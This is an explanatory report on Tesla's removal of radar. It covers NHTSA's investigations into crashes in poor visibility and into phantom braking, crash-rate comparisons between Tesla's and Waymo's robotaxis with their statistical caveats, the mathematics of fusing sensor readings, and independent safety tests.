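Based on reports of the nine crashes, NHTSA suspects that some of the drivers may not have known that visibility had become too poor for FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. That makes Tesla's public statements relevant to the investigation, and NHTSA's July letter lists 15 examples from the company and Musk. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks Tesla whether each example is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

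An email in the investigation file shows that the agency had raised a related concern the year before. Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, questioned a feature that recommended FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy. FSD depends on an attentive driver, so the feature would encourage people to rely on the car when they were least able to supervise it.

Better alerts would not help in the Cybercab, because it has no steering wheel or pedals that a person could use to respond. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opens a separate inquiry, notes the absence of these controls.

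### "Radar Saves Us" and the July 2026 letter

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which isn't public. In July, NHTSA wrote that the document appeared "particularly relevant" to design changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency asked for the messages, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments connected with the document, and for an explanation of how it related to any design changes.

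Electrek argued that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own analysis showing that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but it was guessing from the title and acknowledged that it didn't know the contents. The same title could fit a collection of examples, a proposal that colleagues rejected, or claims that later tests disproved. NHTSA has read the document and considers it relevant, which is better evidence of its importance than the title, but the agency hasn't said what the document shows.

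The test records could matter more than the document itself if they include a count of real hazards that radar detected and cameras missed. Tesla's public account of the change doesn't include that number.

In much of the rest of the letter, NHTSA asks for measurements that a company would ideally have before removing a sensor. It wants to know the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and how accurately the system measures relative speed in each. If Tesla doesn't have those figures or comparable test data, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions. Tesla must also list any kinds of poor visibility the system can't recognise, and give the delay between an obstruction first coming into view and the car alerting the driver.

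NHTSA also asked what Tesla means by "regressions", a term that appears often in Tesla's internal documents. In software, a regression is usually something a new version does worse than an older one. The agency wants the definition, any earlier definitions and the formula for the metric, all of which it would need to understand Tesla's comparisons between versions. The request for validation before and after the 2021 change is part of the same item.

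### What happened to the August deadline

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 items, saying it needed the time to locate and compile the material. NHTSA agreed the next day and moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). They included "Radar Saves Us", the tests before and after 2021, photon counting and the detailed crash records. The August deadline still applied to the other 16, including the detection distances in fog and glare and the change to the alert.

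Tesla doesn't appear to have publicly answered either set of questions, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a recall or closed the case. Tesla may still have met its deadlines by replying in confidence. It did so in the summer of 2025, when it requested confidential treatment for an entire response, leaving no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Failing to respond fully could cost Tesla up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

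### Braking for nothing

The other investigation concerned the opposite error, often called phantom braking. Drivers of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars complained that the car braked suddenly at highway speed with nothing in front of it. When NHTSA opened the case in February 2022, it had received 354 complaints in nine months about a group of about 416,000 cars (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). By 4 May it had received 758, according to its letter to Tesla (NHTSA, 2022).

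The final numbers were much larger. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and lists 1,182 incidents from complaints to the agency and 25,731 from Tesla. After removing duplicates, the total was about 25,900, or roughly one for every 27 cars. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is ordinary braking, while losing 20 mph in one second is close to an emergency stop. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

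Some evidence suggests that the switch to cameras contributed to false braking. The first of these complaints reached NHTSA around the time Tesla began delivering cars without radar, and many drivers described sunny roads with shadows across them. Shadows can confuse a camera but don't reflect radio waves. NHTSA found that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That cautious wording concerns timing, and the agency published no comparison of false braking in cars with and without radar. Radar had also caused false braking, so Tesla may have exchanged one source of the problem for another, and nobody outside the company can tell which design was worse without rates for both.

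Complaint counts are a poor substitute for those rates because they also depend on publicity. NHTSA noted that complaints rose around a recall, news coverage and the opening of its own investigation. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, though some drivers may have got used to the problem and stopped reporting it.

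NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The cars had stayed in their lanes, had not come to a complete stop, and had stayed far enough ahead of the vehicles behind to avoid a collision. The agency added that it had not ruled out a defect. Two months later, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two fatal US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted from the reports why the cars were stationary, and there is no public evidence that phantom braking was involved.

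The two investigations also show that a carmaker hears about false braking more often than about missed hazards. A driver notices nearly every false braking event, and Tesla received tens of thousands of reports. But when the cameras fail in fog and the lane is empty, nothing happens and nobody complains. A company that responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to make its system brake less readily, which can make it miss more real hazards. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and to describe any effect on how often the system missed real hazards.

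## Do crash data show that fewer sensors mean more crashes?

Crash data don't show that fewer sensors mean more crashes. The data show that Waymo's multi-sensor robotaxis crash much less often than human drivers, but the evidence on Tesla's camera-only cars is far less certain. Sensors may explain some of the gap between the two companies, but so may software, maps, the choice of roads and how each company reports its crashes.

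Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, and they carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Tesla has two records, one for supervised driving in customers' cars and one for its robotaxi service. Tesla launched that service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat, and began running it without monitors in January 2026.

### Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same cities. The two sets of crashes were hard to compare because NHTSA required companies in those years to report any contact involving a driverless car, however slight, while human drivers didn't tell the police about more than half of their crashes in 2019.

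The researchers began with 1,692 reports from all companies and removed the duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these because the car wasn't on a public road, a person was driving it, or the event, such as a parking gate's arm touching the car, wasn't what most people would call a crash. They read the written account of each of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both groups, which make up 22% of the 736.

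This test is subjective, but many of the reports mention whether the police were involved, which allows a rough check. The police were involved in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. Those percentages imply about 180 crashes with some police involvement, slightly more than the 159 that the study counted. The coding may have been a little lenient, though not enough to change the result.

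Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the study couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company. Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Both rates leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars weren't yet driverless.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
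|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it is based on only two crashes, which are consistent with a true rate anywhere between 0.4 and 13 per million miles. The overall human rate gives the most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drive the most miles. Weighting each city by Waymo's mileage instead lowers the human rate to about 3.8 and hardly changes Waymo's advantage.

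Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, which is 91% below the rate for human-driven cars. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, which is 40% below the rate for human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate, but this overstates how well its cars protect people in a crash, because 31 of the 64 cars in the police-reportable crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars still drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger.

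### Waymo's newer figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark, and 0.29 crashes that set off an air bag in any vehicle, compared with 1.61. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less frequent. In Austin, where Waymo's mileage had grown to 21 million, air bag crashes were 90% less frequent than for human drivers. The poor early result there was probably due to the small sample.

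Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it publishes the mileage and the report numbers behind them, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. The most debatable choice is the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to account for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment, and their San Francisco figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas.

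Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 is 55% below the Institute's lower human rate of 1.49 for all four cities. This comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo, because its figure includes minor injuries of a kind that human drivers often don't report. Waymo's advantage over the average driver seems real, although the size depends on the method.

### Tesla's supervised cars

Tesla promotes FSD as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's newsletter that criticizes Tesla's safety reports as lax. Whatever the correct figure is, it measures the software and a supervising driver together, so it leaves out software failures that drivers corrected in time. Drivers also decide when to switch FSD on, and they may leave it off in the conditions where it performs worst.

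The type of road also affects crash rates. Motorhead notes that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. City driving is harder, so miles per crash could fall even if the software hadn't changed. This could explain some of the worsening trend that critics point to. For the same reason, a fair comparison between FSD and all human driving requires the same mix of roads.

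The number of crashes has risen. Motorhead counted 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with an air bag deployment in NHTSA's reports for the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Mileage would have had to grow 2.7-fold for the crash rate to stay level, and Motorhead argues that it grew more slowly. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported 236 crashes of all reportable kinds in July, four of them fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths.

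The federal crash counts are hard to interpret, partly because carmakers learn about crashes in different ways. *一个月撞207起创纪录！特斯拉自动驾驶事故超2021年全年* (快科技, 2026), relaying an analysis by Electrek, put Tesla's total at 3,763 crashes, about 85% of all the driver-assistance crashes in the federal data. But Tesla's cars send data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers learn about a crash only if the owner tells them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone.

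Tesla had also redacted the written account in 99.9% of its reports, along with the software version, as confidential business information. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a car was using FSD or the simpler Autopilot, much less whether a missed detection caused the crash. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact very little.

Late reporting adds to the uncertainty. When it opened its audit of Tesla, NHTSA (2025) wrote that the company had submitted many of the overdue reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed. If the fix helped Tesla find crashes that it would previously have missed, better reporting could explain part of the rise in 2026.

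### Tesla's robotaxis with and without monitors

Tesla's robotaxis are easier to compare with Waymo's cars, because both companies must report minor crashes as well as serious ones. According to Fortune (2026), Tesla's robotaxis had been in 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, when Tesla was about to start removing monitors. That is about 17.5 crashes per million miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) points out that the mileage is extrapolated from a chart in Tesla's earnings report.

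Motorhead's later tally, through September 2026, lists 19 crashes with a monitor on board and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by then, so they crashed about 12 times per million miles. On these figures, the crash rate was lower after the monitors left.

This doesn't show that the monitors were useless. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly have been from 10 to 29 crashes per million miles with monitors and from 8 to 18 without them, and those ranges overlap. Tesla also had more time to improve its software before the later miles, and it chose when and where to remove the monitors. If it started on the routes where the cars were doing best, the driverless rate would look good even if the monitors had been preventing crashes.

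Motorhead interprets the monthly figures as a sign that safety is getting worse. The first driverless crashes came in May, and there were three a month from May through July, nine in August and six in September. But the fleet was growing very quickly. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla gave a figure of just over 380,000 unsupervised miles on its 22 July earnings call. If that figure and Motorhead's 2 million are both right, the cars drove about four-fifths of their miles after the period covered by Tesla's figure.

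If that period ended in June, the rate was about 16 crashes per million miles up to then and 11 afterwards. If it ended in late July, the fall was steeper. The numbers are too small and rough to prove an improvement, but they don't fit the claim that crashes grew faster than mileage.

Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" depends on what Tesla considers notable, which it may define as it likes. Motorhead counts six driverless crashes in May and June alone.

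Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*, a partial copy of the federal data, lists at least three automated-driving crashes by Teslas in Austin in September 2025, at 6, 6 and 27 mph, which is consistent in scale with Motorhead's count for the cars with monitors. A year later, a driverless Model Y in Dallas drove over a pothole at 29 mph, and a passenger claimed to have sought medical care. NHTSA's data list this as a crash with a minor injury and hospitalisation, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. It may well be the one driverless crash that Motorhead lists as requiring hospitalisation.

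Motorhead found that a remote employee was driving in five of the robotaxi crashes, three of them since January 2026. In four of the five, the employee took over after the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. These crashes are weak evidence of how well the automated system perceives the road, but they show that a backup can itself cause harm, especially when a remote driver has to steer the car out of a difficult spot. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

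Newer numbers don't yet allow a better estimate. According to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, the Cybercab, whose production version has no steering wheel or pedals, crashed eight times in its first two months of service. *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, from Webtekno, adds that four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and the two with injuries in faster tests with a driver on board. Some of the eight may already be in Motorhead's September total, so adding them to the 24 could count some crashes twice.

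On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised rides or testing before the service began. It would be a mistake to divide the 24 crashes by 10 million miles, which would make the cars look about five times safer than they look using Motorhead's mileage.

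### How the threshold changes the answer

News reports comparing Tesla's robotaxis with human drivers have reached very different results. In January 2026, Electrek calculated that the robotaxis crashed once per 55,000 miles, nine times as often as human drivers, based on one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for humans. EVXL used Tesla's own figure for its human drivers, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and found that the robotaxis crashed four times as often.

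The first comparison counts every robotaxi crash that Tesla had to report, but only the human crashes that were reported to police. Electrek acknowledged this problem and offered a second benchmark of 200,000 miles. The units also don't match, because a robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, while the human figure counts crashes. A typical crash involves nearly two vehicles, so the average vehicle crashes more often than the number of crashes per mile suggests. Waymo's explanation of its methods gives national figures for 2022 of 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The right comparison is 3.3, which is about one crashed vehicle every 300,000 miles rather than one crash every 500,000.

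The reporting threshold greatly affects Waymo's crash rate. Driverless Waymo cars had 372 crashes in the same 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, well above the human rate of 4.06. When Teoh and colleagues counted only the crashes they judged a person would have reported, Waymo's rate fell to 1.28. This like-for-like figure shows Waymo's cars to be much safer than human drivers, while the unfiltered figure would make them look nearly twice as dangerous.

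The same adjustment would lower Tesla's rate from 12 crashes per million miles to about 2.6. The Institute found that 22% of crashes across all the companies it studied were police-reportable. If that share held for Tesla, about five of its 24 driverless crashes would count. The adjusted rate is twice Waymo's and about a third below the human rate. But with only five crashes in 2 million miles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 5.8 per million miles, a range that includes both Waymo's rate and the average driver's.

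This is only an illustration, because the 22% may not fit Tesla. Teoh and colleagues found a share of 18% for Waymo and 35% for Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned. Tesla would match the human rate at a share of about 34%, and at Cruise's share its rate would be 4.3, slightly worse than human drivers. The 22% also comes from years in which companies reported even very minor crashes. NHTSA added a minimum level of property damage for the less serious reports in June 2025, just before Tesla's service began, so a larger share of Tesla's reported crashes is probably serious enough for a police report.

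Comparing the unfiltered rates avoids guessing the share and is less favourable to Tesla. Waymo had 7.4 reported crashes per million miles under the old rule, which included even the slightest contacts, while Tesla had about 12 under a rule that leaves many of them out. But the Institute had already removed incidents in places such as parking garages from Waymo's figure, and Motorhead may not have done the same for Tesla's. Removing a quarter of Tesla's crashes, as the Institute did with its whole sample, would lower its rate to about 9. Tesla's driverless cars probably crash more often than Waymo's did, but the data don't establish by how much.

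### Why the gap can't be put down to sensors

If Tesla's robotaxis do crash more often than Waymo's, the missing radar and lidar are one possible reason among several. The companies wrote their driving software separately, serve different cities at different speeds, and handle stuck cars differently. Waymo had also been running driverless cars for years before Tesla started, and its cars keep to urban roads that it has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes. Any of these differences could change the crash rate.

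Comparing Waymo with Tesla's supervised cars is even harder. Private Teslas have drivers who can prevent crashes, they are driven on every kind of road in every state, and only their fairly serious crashes enter the federal data.

Extra sensors don't guarantee a good record. Cruise's cars also had radar and lidar, and 41 of their driverless crashes in 2022 and 2023 were serious enough for the Institute to count. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company stopped driverless service in October 2023. Cruise's mileage isn't public in enough detail to calculate a crash rate, but if only sensors mattered, Cruise should have done about as well as Waymo.

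A company's total crash rate is also a poor measure of a sensor's effect. The Institute judged that Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. In most of the others, somebody else made the mistake, and a better view of the road might not have helped.

The effect could be smaller still for radar, which is most useful in conditions such as fog and glare. Suppose that 2% of crashes happen in such conditions and that removing the radar doubles that number. The total then rises by only 2%. A researcher would need something like 40,000 crashes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change that small. Radar might have prevented crashes like the nine in NHTSA's investigation of poor visibility, but nine crashes are too few to notice in Tesla's totals.

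### The comparison that would come closest

A much better comparison became possible when Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y in the spring of 2021. Cars built in May lacked the radar fitted to those built in March, but were otherwise nearly the same and were bought by similar people. Comparing the two groups' crash rates over the following months, in the same states and on the same kinds of road, would remove most of the differences that distort a comparison with Waymo.

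The most informative measure would be how often each group ran into the vehicle ahead, particularly at night and in bad weather. It would also matter how often other drivers hit them from behind, since a car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be hit that way. Crashes in which someone hit a parked Tesla would provide a check, because radar can't affect those and any difference between the groups would have to come from something else.

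The comparison could still mislead, because Tesla's early limits on Autosteer in the new cars may have prevented crashes and hidden any harm from removing radar. It would also have to exclude each older car once new software stopped using its radar.

The public crash data don't allow a direct comparison of Teslas with and without radar. NHTSA withholds the last six characters of each car's identification number, which contain its serial number. The remaining characters give the model year and factory, but Tesla built 2021 cars both with and without radar, so outsiders can't tell which 2021 cars had it. They could compare 2020 cars with 2022 cars instead, but those differ more in age and have other hardware changes.

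Insurers have better data because they know each car's full identification number and hear about many crashes that never reach the police. They may not know whether Autopilot was on, but that matters less because the loss of radar also affected automatic emergency braking, which works when a person is driving. Insurance data have already proved useful for robotaxis. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims against Waymo's cars with claims against people driving recent models.

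Tesla could have measured the effect of removing radar more reliably than any insurer. When it switched its existing cars from radar to cameras through a software update, it could have sent the update to a randomly chosen half first. The two halves would have had the same mix of drivers, roads and weather, and Tesla would have had mileage and crash records for both.

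## Can removing a sensor make a car safer?

Removing a sensor can make a car safer if the sensor's false readings cause more crashes than its correct ones prevent. This can happen when software gives a poor sensor too much weight, though a firm can usually fix that by reducing the weight. Several public tests show that Tesla's cars brake well without radar in good visibility, but none shows that removing radar made them safer.

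### The argument from conflict

In August 2025, Uber's chief executive said that all of the company's self-driving partners combined cameras, radar and lidar, and that this was probably the right approach. Musk disagreed, writing that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention," Teslarati reported. He argued that when readings from those sensors conflict with the cameras, it isn't clear which to trust, and this uncertainty adds risk. He said Tesla had become safer by relying on cameras alone.

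The argument is strongest for the kind of radar Tesla was using. Yoney (2021), in *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru*, notes that radar has poor vertical resolution, so an overpass can look like something on the road. Speed readings don't help much. According to the anonymous notes on Karpathy's talk, *Tesla Vision*, nearly everything the radar picks up apart from the car ahead is stationary. A stopped car therefore looks much like a bridge or a manhole cover, and the software has to brake for some bridges or ignore some stopped cars.

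Radar also takes up engineers' time. According to TechTalks, Karpathy said that about 20 people were training Tesla's neural networks full-time. On a team that small, moving even a few people from radar to vision could noticeably improve vision, and the car would benefit from that on every mile but from radar only occasionally.

Musk went further and said that sensor conflict was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public that November, with lidar and radar still on its cars.

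In 2016 Tesla planned to deal with false echoes while keeping radar. It would compile a "whitelist" of signs and bridges that look like threats on radar but are safe, according to Fortune (2016). The radar would not trigger braking until the data showed that "false braking events would be rare", and its influence would then increase gradually. This is an example of silent running, in which a system records what it would have done but can't act. The plan can't have worked completely, since Karpathy was still showing needless slowdowns under bridges five years later. But it shows that a firm can keep a sensor while limiting its power to brake the car.

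### How software combines two readings

Suppose a camera measures the distance to the car ahead as 50 metres and a radar measures it as 55. The camera's typical error (its standard deviation) is 2 metres and the radar's is 4. Real radars usually measure distance better than cameras, so these numbers favour Musk's side.

The software doesn't have to pick a winner. The standard method weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its typical error. The variances here are 4 and 16, so the camera gets 80% of the weight and the radar 20%:

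estimate = 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 51 metres

If the two errors are independent, the variance of the combined estimate is 1 ÷ (1/4 + 1/16) = 3.2, so its typical error is 1.79 metres. Adding the worse sensor therefore makes the error about a tenth smaller than with the camera alone.

If the software weights the readings correctly, a second sensor can't make the estimate worse on average, because a useless reading would get no weight. Karpathy said vision was about 100 times better than radar. If he meant that vision's variance was 100 times smaller, the radar would get about 1% of the weight and reduce the variance by about 1%, which may not justify its cost.

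The harm comes from getting the weights wrong:

| How the software treats the radar | Weight on radar | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0% | 2.00 m |
| Weights it correctly | 20% | 1.79 m |
| Averages the two readings equally | 50% | 2.24 m |
| Assumes the radar's typical error is 1 m | 80% | 3.22 m |

The pair is more accurate than the camera alone as long as the radar gets less than twice its correct weight, which here means less than 40%. In the last row, the pair would be less accurate than the camera alone, and the software would also greatly underestimate its typical error, calculating it as 0.89 metres.

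If shared causes give the two sensors' errors a correlation of 0.5, adding this radar to this camera does not improve accuracy, even with the best possible weights. Software that treats the errors as independent and keeps the 80/20 split has a typical error of 2.12 metres, slightly worse than the camera alone.

Modern systems often learn from examples how to combine sensors. In Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov explained that each type of sensor on the company's cars has its own encoder, a network that turns raw readings into a form the rest of the system can use. The system then merges the encoders' outputs into a single view. A system trained this way can learn to discount radar echoes near bridges, but it may weight the sensors wrongly in conditions that are rare in its training data.

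### Why disagreement is useful

Averaging makes sense only if both sensors have measured the same object. If the radar reading is 20 metres because of a manhole cover, the weighted average is 44 metres, where there is nothing. The software therefore has to check first whether the gap between the readings is plausible. These two sensors typically differ by about 4.5 metres, so a gap of 5 metres is ordinary, but one of 30 metres almost certainly means that a sensor is wrong or that the two have detected different objects.

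When a car's sensors disagree, the car has to decide whether there is a hazard. Elon Musk asked in 2021 which sensor to believe in that case, and the answer depends on the conditions.

Suppose the radar returns an echo from 99% of real hazards and from 1% of empty stretches of road. An echo then multiplies the odds of a hazard by 99. In clear daylight the camera misses only one hazard in a thousand, so an empty camera view divides the odds by about a thousand. The two readings together make a hazard about ten times less likely than before, and the car should carry on. But in fog that hides half of all hazards from the camera, an empty view only halves the odds. The same pair of readings now makes a hazard about 50 times more likely, and the car should slow down. (This assumes that, in any given weather, one sensor's mistakes don't depend on the other's.)

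A rule that always favours the camera when sensors disagree would be right in daylight but wrong in fog. The software therefore has to detect when the cameras are impaired, which Tesla's degradation detection failed to do in the crashes NHTSA reviewed. Comparing the cameras with radar can help, but a camera-only car can't do this. If the radar repeatedly picks up vehicles that the cameras miss, the cameras probably have a problem.

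Tesla used the same idea in development, when its engineers used disagreements between camera and radar to help find clips that needed correction. TechTalks quoted Karpathy as saying that with recorded data and hindsight, "you can do a much better job of calmly fusing" the sensors. He evidently thought radar data was still useful, at least when the software had plenty of time.

A moving car doesn't have that time. If it slows down for every conflict between sensors, it will repeatedly brake for nothing, so frequent false alarms are a real drawback in a sensor. Musk's argument therefore has some force against a cheap radar. It is weaker against lidar, which measures shapes finely enough to distinguish most bridges from trucks.

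### The 2021 retests

Tesla lost several safety designations when it dropped radar, before anyone had independently tested the new cars. In May 2021, after a briefing from Tesla, NHTSA changed its website to show that Model 3s built from 27 April lacked forward collision warning, lane departure warning and two emergency braking functions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) withdrew its Top Safety Pick+ award. The product-testing organisation Consumer Reports withdrew its Top Pick status and cut the car's score from 78 to 75, according to its article *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award*. *Safety Groups Downgrade Tesla Models for Dumping Radar*, published by The Truth About Cars, pointed out that Consumer Reports hadn't tested whether the cameras made up for the missing radar.

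IIHS tested a camera-only Model 3 in June. The car got the top grade, Superior, for avoiding other vehicles and the next grade down, Advanced, for avoiding pedestrians. The version with radar had earned the same grades. David Aylor, who managed the tests, told Consumer Reports that performance "seems to be similar for both systems". The Model 3 got both awards back.

By December, the camera-only Model Y had earned Superior grades in both tests, and so had the camera-only Model 3 after a software update, Shepardson reported for Reuters. Model 3s built earlier, with radar, stayed at Advanced for pedestrians. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Model Y Regains Top IIHS Top Safety Pick + Status* concluded that the new system was better than the old one. But the camera-only Model 3 had also earned only Advanced in June, so the improvement came from the update. Removing radar could have helped indirectly if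 it gave the engineers more time to work on that update.

IIHS's *2021 Tesla Model Y* lists eight tests, and the car avoided a collision in all of them. It approached another vehicle at 12 and 25 mph, a child and an adult crossing the road at the same speeds, and an adult in line with the road at 25 and 37 mph. The pedestrian tests took place in daylight. These are good results for emergency braking at low speed, but they can't show whether the cameras would detect a stopped car early enough on a highway, let alone in fog. A car braking hard needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 70 metres from 70 mph.

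Tesla also did well in more recent tests. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* reports that Model Ys built since 12 November 2025 were the first cars to pass the agency's new driver-assistance tests, which cover pedestrian braking, lane keeping and blind spots. The announcement doesn't give the number of other models tested. Still, cameras seem good enough to meet the official standards for a supervised car in ordinary conditions.

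### The Chinese highway tests

In a July 2025 test, Tesla's cars outperformed several rivals that had lidar. Dongchedi, a Chinese car website owned by ByteDance, closed a highway and ran 36 cars through six dangerous situations with driver assistance switched on. It worked with the state broadcaster CCTV, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025).

Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes the situations. In one, the car ahead swerved, revealing a stopped car. Two involved construction zones, one at night with a truck sticking out into the lane. In another, an unlit car was parked across two lanes in the dark. The last two were a vehicle merging aggressively and a boar running across the road.

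Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six scenarios. The Model X drove into a construction zone, and the Model 3 hit the boar, which only the Model X avoided. The best car from the Chinese brand Aito passed three, while a Leapmotor C10 with lidar drove into the back of a truck at night. Tesla also did well in Dongchedi's second test, on city driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*.

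This is good evidence that a car with more sensors isn't always safer. Two of the situations were in the dark, where lidar should have an advantage, but cars with lidar still crashed. A sensor can't help if the software reacts badly to what the sensor detects. Many of the cars swerved towards an occupied lane before braking, and lost the time they needed to stop.

Dongchedi's test is much weaker evidence that lidar made those cars worse. To check that, Dongchedi would have had to retest the same cars with the lidar off and software adapted to work without it. Tesla had also been selling driver assistance since 2014, before some of its rivals existed.

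The scores are also very rough. If the six situations were a random sample of dangerous ones, a car that passed five could have a true pass rate anywhere from 36% to over 99%. Results varied within brands, with Aito's M8 passing only one of six tests while the cheaper M7 passed two of five. Some cars missed tests because they were damaged or because Dongchedi entered only each brand's best car in some of the harder ones. The "216 crashes" in the headline is 36 cars times six tests, the number of runs if every car had attempted every test. None of the tests took place in heavy rain or fog.

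### What Waymo says cameras miss

Dolgov accepts that people drive with their eyes, and that cameras alone are a reasonable choice for driver assistance. But he argues that for a driverless car that is much safer than a human, "weak sensing" makes progress level off too early. Each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much effort as the last. A company that extrapolates from its early gains could therefore choose sensors that can never make its cars that safe.

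He showed several cases. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera image was almost blank while lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. At night, lidar detected people climbing over a concrete barrier and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. When a branch got stuck on a car and the wipers couldn't remove it, the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

These cases have the same weakness as the clips Karpathy showed in 2021, because the company chose them itself. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls multiple types of sensor "indispensable", again without figures. The physical point is still sound, because better software can extract more from a dim image but can't recover light that never reached the lens.

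In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said that when the company trained its models, visibility was far better with all three types of sensor than with one or more removed. This comparison is fair only if Waymo retrained the models without the missing sensors, because a model trained with all three types will perform poorly if one is suddenly removed. Axios doesn't report whether Waymo did this.

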